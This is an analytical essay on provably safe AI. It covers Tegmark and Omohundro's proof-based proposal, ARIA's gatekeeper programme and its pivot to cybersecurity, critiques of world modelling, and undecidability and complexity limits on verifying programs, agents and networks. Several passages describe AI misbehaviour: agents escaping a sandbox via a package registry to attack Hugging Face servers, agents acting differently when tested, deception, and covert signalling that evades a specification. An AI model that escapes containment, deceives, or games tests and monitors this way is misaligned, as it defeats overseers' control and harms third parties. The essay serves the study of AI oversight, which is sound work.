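Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, go further, arguing that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They give three main reasons. First, no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. Second, people can easily check a proof without trusting whoever produced it, and one checker for ordinary mathematics is only about 300 lines of code. Third, if no proof of safety exists, a hostile AGI will probably find the weakness and exploit it. They consider training models to share human preferences inadequate, partly because anyone can misuse a model whose weights are public.

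Their plan relies on proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. Chips would run no other code. In their example, terrorists use an AGI to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory and spread it with drones. The design software, the chips, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the terrorists would have to get past all of them.

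The argument doesn't fully support its conclusion. Only a proof can provide a mathematical guarantee, almost by definition, but that doesn't show that people can obtain such a guarantee for a drone. A theorem also applies to a machine only while the machine and its surroundings satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. They propose extending the specifications to cover the hardware, with sensors that erase their secret keys when somebody tampers with them.

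### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme to develop these ideas. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, planned a "gatekeeper", an AI-based workflow that would let an autonomous system act only within agreed limits. AI models would help experts write a world model and a specification, and people would audit both. Other AI models would search for proofs and train a controller that was easy to verify.

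In one version, a verifier checks before each action that a simple backup controller could still bring the system to safety afterwards. If the check fails or runs out of time, the backup takes over. This is safe because the previous check showed that the backup could recover.

The 2024 plan had three technical areas: mathematical languages and tools, machine learning, and applications. Dalrymple wanted a demonstration in at least one field, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing clinical trials, where full use would be worth billions of pounds. He hoped success would persuade governments and companies to use the most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. He calculated that this could work if it made the world safe enough within 15 years and delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI in the meantime.

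ARIA (2024) offered £3.5 million for theory in the programme's first call for proposals. A later call, described in Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, offered £14.2 million for a software platform and interfaces between people and the tools. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams joined the applications area.

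ARIA then abandoned the machine learning area, on which it had planned to spend £18 million. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that new AI models had repeatedly exceeded his expectations, and that he now expected many of the abilities he had wanted to fund to arrive without ARIA's help. ARIA also cancelled the second phase of its physical applications, which would have used the gatekeeper. A gatekeeper offers no protection when users run an AI system without it, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

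Nora Ammann, who took over as director, set out the programme's new plan in May 2026 in *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of its thesis. She considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. It has two technical areas. The first, Tooling, received the £18 million and covers theory, a platform on which many AI agents can write and check proofs at once, ways for people to steer and audit that work, and who decides which risks are acceptable. The second, Applications, starts with cybersecurity and may move on to physical systems as the tools improve. The programme ends in late 2027.

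ARIA has since awarded £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets range from software for containing AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. A further call offers each team £2.5 million to £3.5 million. Teams work in eight-week cycles while a separate red team attacks each verified system. The attacks are a sensible addition because a skilled attacker looks for whatever the proof's assumptions left out.

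The results so far are mostly foundational. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes those people described. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists some theory projects as closed, including one led by Vanessa Kosoy, and others as active, including one on supermartingale certificates. ARIA has not yet shown a gatekeeper controlling a real grid or supply chain, which was the central promise in 2024.

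Better evidence for the new direction comes from an earlier American military programme that Ammann cites, in which verified components, including the seL4 microkernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems such as a crewed helicopter. This suggests that verified software can keep attackers out of a physical machine, but the proofs did not cover whether the helicopter would fly safely.

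### Whether anyone can model enough of the world

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* names two critiques as the most substantive, an article by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds. Dickson mainly objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not physical things. For example, engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, but by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Dickson expects at best guarantees about rough approximations of the world over short periods, which he says engineers rightly call estimates.

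Martinez Suñe, who now works on ARIA's programme, replied that guaranteed safe AI does not promise a failure rate of zero, since a specification can allow a stated probability of harm. This fairly describes what Dalrymple and colleagues propose, but it defends Tegmark and Omohundro less well, because they write about making sure that an AGI "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons". It also does not fully answer Dickson, since the 0.62% limit for the battery was already a probability and was still wrong by a factor of nearly fifty in the cupboard.

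Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a system that checks whether the risk from a DNA sequence stays below a cautious limit. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The starting data are also missing. A map of one cubic millimetre of brain, about a millionth of the whole, took up 1.4 petabytes. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compares the proposal to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

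This objection is strong against a proof that a sequence is harmless, but Dickson goes too far in saying that only a full simulation of the body could predict a virus's effects precisely enough to be useful. A DNA synthesiser could refuse every sequence that is not on an approved list, and proving that it does so requires no biology, but researchers could not order anything new. A rule that blocks only known pathogens would be less restrictive, but it would miss a virus that nobody has seen before.

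Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the general objection. They argue that any approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so accurate enough models of the world must be possible. The first argument seems right. In the second, they overlook that an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a proof of safety has to cover every plan. An AI system's predictions might also be accurate but not in a form that people could audit.

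Human behaviour is the hardest case. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest defining a set of things a person might do and proving the system safe for all of them. This could work for a pedestrian who might step into the road. But a commenter under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could make a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI system will not exploit it. If the set contains every possible reaction to a message, some reactions will be harmful and no message can be proved safe. To exclude any reaction, the modeller has to know which messages could manipulate people.

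Another commenter called it "risible" to claim that useful sound approximations are feasible, and added that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. The second point is mistaken, because the guarantee depends on the world model, which monitoring tests.

Even purely digital effects can be hard to cover in a proof. A commenter on Dickson's article distinguished between proving that a program does what its owner wants and proving that it harms nothing else. A program might send a series of normal requests that trigger an unknown bug in an old database server on the internet. To rule this out, the proof would need a model of every system the program might contact, including its bugs.

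Dickson's last objection is that it is hard to establish that a proof applies to a particular machine. Someone who receives a proof about a DNA synthesiser cannot easily confirm that the machine on the bench has the same circuits and no hidden additions, and someone who uses a chatbot over the internet has no access to the machine at all. Dalrymple and colleagues had said that such proofs would require little trust between the parties. Ammann now lists linking a proof to a machine as an open problem, because people who did not produce the proof need good reason to believe that it applies to the system they are dealing with.

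### Closing the gap or adding layers

Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew a different conclusion. He argued that known physics already describes everything in ordinary life, that engineers have tested models built on it, and that people can design new machines whose safety can be proved. Other commenters objected that nobody derives how water freezes from fundamental physics without measurements to guide the approximations. Omohundro also reported that several experts expected that by 2026 AI would prove theorems as well as someone with a PhD, and he thought many safety applications would follow. But Dickson had predicted that AI would help more with proofs than with models of the world. ARIA's move towards software, where good models already exist, fits that prediction.

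Quinn Dougherty distinguishes between code that fails to meet its specification and a specification that fails to match what people need from the world. A proof rules out the first failure but not the second, which covers both the specification gap and the modelling gap. A proof also does not rule out side channels, such as a chip that reveals a secret key through its power use while running correct code. He therefore treats proofs as one layer of defence among several, even if one verified component has no flaws of its own.

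According to Dougherty, Omohundro told him that he would rather try to close the gap between the model and the world than fully embrace layered defence. The practical difference may be small for now, since Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend several layers of protection and both sides want verified software in important infrastructure. Under Dougherty's own proposal, which resembles a small gatekeeper, an AI system could affect the world only by submitting code with a proof that the code meets a specification from its overseers. This avoids modelling biology or psychology, but it protects people only from what the specification forbids the code to do.

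The layered view currently has better support, because some verified software has withstood attack, while nobody has closed the gap for a complicated physical system. Hatfield-Dodds also broadly favours using AI to build verified software, but warns that this does not replace work on the safety of AI systems themselves.

### Whether a verified system is transparent

Dalrymple and colleagues state that their guarantee would hold even if the AI system remained impossible to interpret. Verification therefore limits what a system does without necessarily making it more transparent. Suppose one battery controller tries to keep the battery cool, while another would overheat it if the verifier allowed that. If both stop charging at 42 °C, both pass, and an inspector cannot use the proof to tell them apart.

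The limit also applies only to effects that the specification covers. A controller could vary its charging times slightly to signal to an outsider when the owner is away, and the bound on temperature would still hold. To rule that out, an inspector would need a second specification, such as noninterference, and a model of who can observe the charging.

The case for trusting the system does become more transparent. Regulators and the public could read the world model and the specification, and challenge an assumption such as the 0.1 chance of warming. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this to make democratic oversight easier. They also expect the world model and specification to be simpler to explain than the AI system itself, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a winning strategy. But as AI systems write more of these models, people will have to read and understand more text before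 they can challenge anything in it.

Tegmark and Omohundro offer more to someone who wants to know how a system works. They expect that the most powerful deployed systems will generally not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify easily. Instead, AI would extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof. An inspector could then read the program that runs, if it were short and clear enough to follow. Tegmark's team has done this for a network that adds numbers, but nobody has done it for a modern language model.

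## What no general method can decide

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. (His own version was about whether a machine ever prints a given symbol.) If a program H could do this, someone could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. D loops forever if H's answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When D receives its own text, it stops exactly when H's answer is that it doesn't, so H is wrong about D.

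Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to almost any question about what a program computes. If a property depends only on what a program returns for each input, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

The proof shows that any such procedure would solve the halting problem. Let L be a program that loops forever on every input, and suppose L lacks the property but some program Q has it. (If L has the property, use the opposite property instead.) Given any program M, write a new program that first runs M, ignores the result, and then behaves exactly like Q. If M stops, the new program computes what Q computes, so it has the property. If M never stops, the new program never returns anything, so it lacks the property, as L does. A procedure that could always tell whether a program has the property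 could therefore tell whether any given M stops, which no procedure can do.

"This program sorts lists" is a property of this kind, so no procedure can tell all correct sorting programs from all the others. Whether a program escapes from a sandbox (an isolated environment for running untrusted programs) depends on what happens during a run, not only on what the program returns. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) shows that the same construction still works for this property. It requires an unsafe program to serve as Q and a way to run any other computation first without causing or preventing the violation.

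Rice's theorem applies only to a procedure that always returns an answer and is right about every program. The theorem doesn't cover a tool that may return "unknown" or one that accepts only some programs. In Lean, for example, users can't reason about a recursive function until there is a proof that it stops. This requirement excludes some functions that do stop, but programmers can usually rewrite them. The theorem also doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe.

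### Why induction usually works

People who verify software reply that ordinary code rarely resembles the programs in these proofs, and that induction can handle most of it. The usual tool is an invariant, a statement about the program's state that is true at the start, stays true after every step, and rules out any violation of the property being proved. Checking each condition involves only a single state or a single step, so a finite proof can cover runs of any length.

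For the software that holds an agent's messages until a manager approves them, a suitable invariant is that every message in the outbox has an approval in the log. The invariant holds at the start because the outbox is empty. It continues to hold because recording an approval only adds to the log, and the one step that moves a message to the outbox checks for its approval first. If the software sends messages only from the outbox, it never sends an unapproved one. If a programmer later adds a step that lets managers withdraw approval, that step can break the invariant, because the message may already be in the outbox. The proof then fails until the programmer makes the step remove the message from the outbox as well.

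Programmers usually have some reason to believe that a loop works, and that reason can often be turned into an invariant. The proofs about seL4 and about Claude's 239 entry points support this. Exceptions are easy to write, though. A loop that follows the halving and tripling rule of the Collatz conjecture until it reaches 1 will stop for every positive whole number only if the conjecture is true. Still, Rice's theorem constrains practice very little when developers write code they intend to prove correct, and Kang and Kim recommend building systems that contain AI agents this way from the start. Induction is harder to use on a trained network, because nobody chose the weights with an invariant in mind.

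### One bad run and one good proof

Kang and Kim compare two kinds of statement. In simplified notation,

$$\mathrm{Safe}(P):\ \forall x\,\forall s\;\neg\mathrm{Viol}(P,x,s), \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Provable}(\sigma):\ \exists p\;\mathrm{Prf}(p,\sigma).$$

Here $\mathrm{Viol}(P,x,s)$ means that program $P$, given input $x$, breaks the rule within $s$ steps, and $\mathrm{Prf}(p,\sigma)$ means that $p$ is a proof of the statement $\sigma$. A computer can check either in a limited time, by running the program for $s$ steps or by reading the proof. Logicians call a "for all" statement about something checkable Π1 and a "there is" statement Σ1. The claim that a program is safe is Π1, so one bad run refutes it, but no number of good runs establishes it. The claim that a statement is provable is Σ1, so finding a proof establishes it, but failing to find one, however many times, doesn't show that none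 exists.

In their example of the first kind, from July 2026, agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model were attempting hacking tasks in an isolated test environment with the usual safeguards switched off. They escaped through the package registry, the one component with limited internet access. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and ran code on dozens of its servers. OpenAI had tested the environment, but the agents combined several vulnerabilities that nobody had known about. Three months later OpenAI released its 722 mathematics papers. Kang and Kim argue that in both cases an AI system proposed candidates and a mechanical check kept the ones that worked. Unlike mathematicians, who want the search to succeed, the people who run a sandbox want there to be no vulnerabilities to find.

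A better AI system does not remove this limit. Suppose a tool tries attacks on a program, up to some fixed number, and reports "none found" if they all fail. Kang and Kim prove that the tool will report "none found" for infinitely many unsafe programs, however well it chooses its attacks. If there were only finitely many such programs, someone could list them in a table and correct those answers, and the corrected tool would decide safety for every program, which is impossible. This result does not limit how well the tool performs on the programs people use, so a tool that finds more attacks is still worth having.

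Real computers have limited memory, so in principle someone could check every state a machine can reach. But one kilobyte of memory already has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits. For most systems, the practical choice is therefore still between a sample of tests and a proof that doesn't go through the states one by one. A sandbox doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody has to establish that every way out passes through its monitor. In July, the monitor didn't cover one way out, the registry.

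A proof of safety requires less trust in the proof system's axioms than some other proofs do, because the axioms only need to be consistent. Suppose they proved that $P$ is safe when it isn't. Some run of $P$ would then break the rule, and since that run is a finite calculation, the axioms would also prove that it happens, contradicting the proof of safety. People therefore rely on the consistency of one shared set of axioms, which logicians have studied for about a century, rather than on a new assumption for every program. The claim that the kernel accepts only valid proofs is also Π1, and one bad proof refuted it for Lean's kernel in July 2026.

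For any given set of axioms, some safe programs can't be proved safe. One example is a program that searches for a contradiction in those axioms and does something unsafe only if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program is safe, but by Gödel's theorem its safety can't be proved from them. Nobody needs to deploy such a program, so this limit rarely matters in practice.

The analysis needs a definition of $\mathrm{Viol}$, which is a more serious difficulty for transparency. "This agent never deceives its user" is a Π1 claim only if a computer can detect deception in a finished run. Without such a test, an inspector could watch the agent deceive somebody and still be unable to refute the claim formally.

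### Agents that somebody has modified

Nayebi defines corrigibility to cover shutdown and honesty, and also considers what happens if an attacker rewrites the agent. He proves that no procedure can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent has any chance of ever breaking the corrigibility rules. For any program, one can build an agent that runs the program and breaks a rule if and only if the program halts. A procedure that could decide whether every such agent is safe would therefore solve the halting problem.

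The result concerns arbitrary agents, and Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to restrict which kinds of agent they build. But a company that deploys a particular agent can store a hash of the code and weights it approved and refuse to run anything else, without having to work out whether an altered version is safe. This check would not stop an attacker who changes the agent's behaviour through the text it reads.

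Nayebi instead considers only the first $H$ steps. If each step has finitely many possible outcomes, the question becomes decidable, because an overseer could in principle check every sequence of outcomes. Nayebi also states that a fast randomised procedure can decide whether the chance of a violation within $H$ steps is exactly zero, without revealing private data.

His proof does not establish this. The procedure runs the agent many times, adds noise to protect privacy, and answers "safe" if the estimated rate of violations is below one quarter. An agent that breaks the rules in one run out of ten would usually pass. There is probably no fast procedure for the exact question. An agent could guess the solution to a logic puzzle at random and misbehave only if the guess is right. Its chance of misbehaving is zero exactly when the puzzle has no solution, and most computer scientists doubt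 that any fast method can determine, for every puzzle, whether a solution exists.

Sampling can still support a weaker claim. If 2,995 independent runs contain no violation, an overseer can be 95% confident that the chance of a violation within $H$ steps is below one in a thousand. Nayebi notes that safety testers already use horizons of thousands of tokens, so this approach is practical. The result doesn't cover step $H+1$, or an agent that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

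### Deciding whether a text can be translated

Bastounis and colleagues, who compared the two versions of the Navier–Stokes proof, also prove a theorem about translation into formal languages. They imagine a textbook that lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients. The author picks one, $p$, and defines $N$ as the smallest natural number $n$ for which

$$p(n, x_1, \dots, x_k) = 0$$

has no solution in natural numbers $x_1, \dots, x_k$. The author then sets $r = 1/(N+1)$ and remarks that $(r+1)^2 = r^2 + 2r + 1$.

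The remark has a meaning only if $N$ exists. If $p$ is $x_1 + x_2 - n$, $N$ does not exist, because $x_1 = n$ and $x_2 = 0$ is a solution for every $n$. Lean can still accept a translation, because its library's operation for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. $N$ then becomes 0, $r$ becomes 1, and Lean correctly proves the identity for a number that the author failed to define.

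Whether $N$ exists is a question of the form "is there an $n$ such that, for all $x_1, \dots, x_k$, …?". Bastounis and colleagues prove that when there are nine or more unknowns, no procedure can answer it for every polynomial, even with a device that solves the halting problem. Definitions that alternate more often between "there is" and "for all" lead to still harder questions, with no upper limit on the difficulty. This is the basis for their informal claim that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem".

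The theorem assumes a translator that must always either give a faithful translation or report that none exists. It doesn't apply to a translator that may answer "I can't tell". Mathematicians face the same limit, so they expect whoever defines $N$ to prove that it exists. A translator could similarly list the existence of $N$ as an unproved assumption for the author to resolve. The theorem is therefore about worst cases, and a company's rules for its agents are unlikely to depend on an unsolved question about polynomials. In practice, translators mostly fail for more ordinary reasons, such as dropping an assumption.

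Another limit affects every translation into a formal specification. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) notes that no program can check the specification against what its user intended, because only the user knows that. This limit applies in practice as well as in the worst case, so somebody has to show the user examples and ask whether they match what was intended.

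### How hard it is to find a circuit

The obstacle to finding circuits inside a neural network of fixed size is the time a search may take. Undecidability is not an obstacle, because such a network always finishes its calculation. A problem is NP-hard if a fast (polynomial-time) method for it would also provide fast methods for a huge family of search problems for which nobody has found one. Most computer scientists believe that no such methods exist.

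*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies multi-layer perceptrons, a simple kind of network that also forms part of transformers. One task is to find a circuit with at most a given number of neurons that produces the same output as the whole network on just one input. This is NP-hard even for shallow networks. Some of the other tasks are harder still, and many of the tasks studied remain hard even if an approximate answer is good enough.

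They also identified easier tasks that are still useful, such as finding a quasi-minimal circuit. This is a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one known neuron it needs to do so, though it may also contain neurons it doesn't need. Such a circuit is easy to find when the behaviour concerns a single input. The whole network works and an empty circuit doesn't, so if someone adds the neurons one at a time, at some point a failing circuit must start to work. A binary search finds such a point in about 20 tests for a million neurons. An inspector then knows one neuron that the circuit needs, but not the smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour.

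All these hardness results concern the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis by arguing that researchers know too little about trained networks to say which easier cases those networks fall into. They also point to experiments in which existing methods found circuits that disagreed with one another or with the network. Those experiments are weaker evidence of hardness, since another method might still solve the problem.

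Other results suggest that verification can be worth attempting even when it is hard. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) lists several properties of networks, including noninterference, that are as hard to verify as showing that a logic puzzle has no solution. Hadad and colleagues nevertheless used a verifier on problems of similar difficulty and obtained proofs about circuits in small image networks. Language models remain far too large for such verifiers, but nobody has proved that trained networks of that size are among the worst cases.

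A small change to the question can make it much easier or harder to answer. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) studies explanations that list enough facts about an input to make a model's decision likely. Suppose a lender's model refuses only applicants who have debts and no job, and that all four combinations of debts and job are equally common. An applicant with debts and a job is accepted. If nothing is known about the applicant, the chance of acceptance is 75%. Learning about the debts lowers it to 50%, and learning about the job as well raises it to 100%. Because an extra fact can make an explanation worse, a method that drops facts one at a time can stop too early.

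Averaged over all applicants, the chance that two people who share the known facts get the same decision is 62.5% with no facts, 75% with debts alone, and 100% with both facts. Bassan and colleagues prove that adding a fact never lowers this average. Dropping facts one at a time therefore leads, in polynomial time, to an explanation from which no more facts can be dropped. This works even for a neural network, provided that a fixed set of examples is used in place of all possible inputs. The corresponding task for a single decision is NP-hard.

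Restricting a question to realistic inputs can make it harder to answer. In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) consider a decision tree that tells pictures of the digit 0 from pictures of the digit 1. A decision tree is a model that works through a series of simple questions. A fast method can find a set of pixels that guarantees the answer "0" whatever the other pixels are. Removing any pixel from the set would break the guarantee. But some ways of filling in the other pixels produce pictures that are neither digit, and an inspector may reasonably want to ignore them. That requires a second model, often a neural network, to recognise realistic pictures. Finding such a set then becomes NP-hard, even though the decision tree has not changed.
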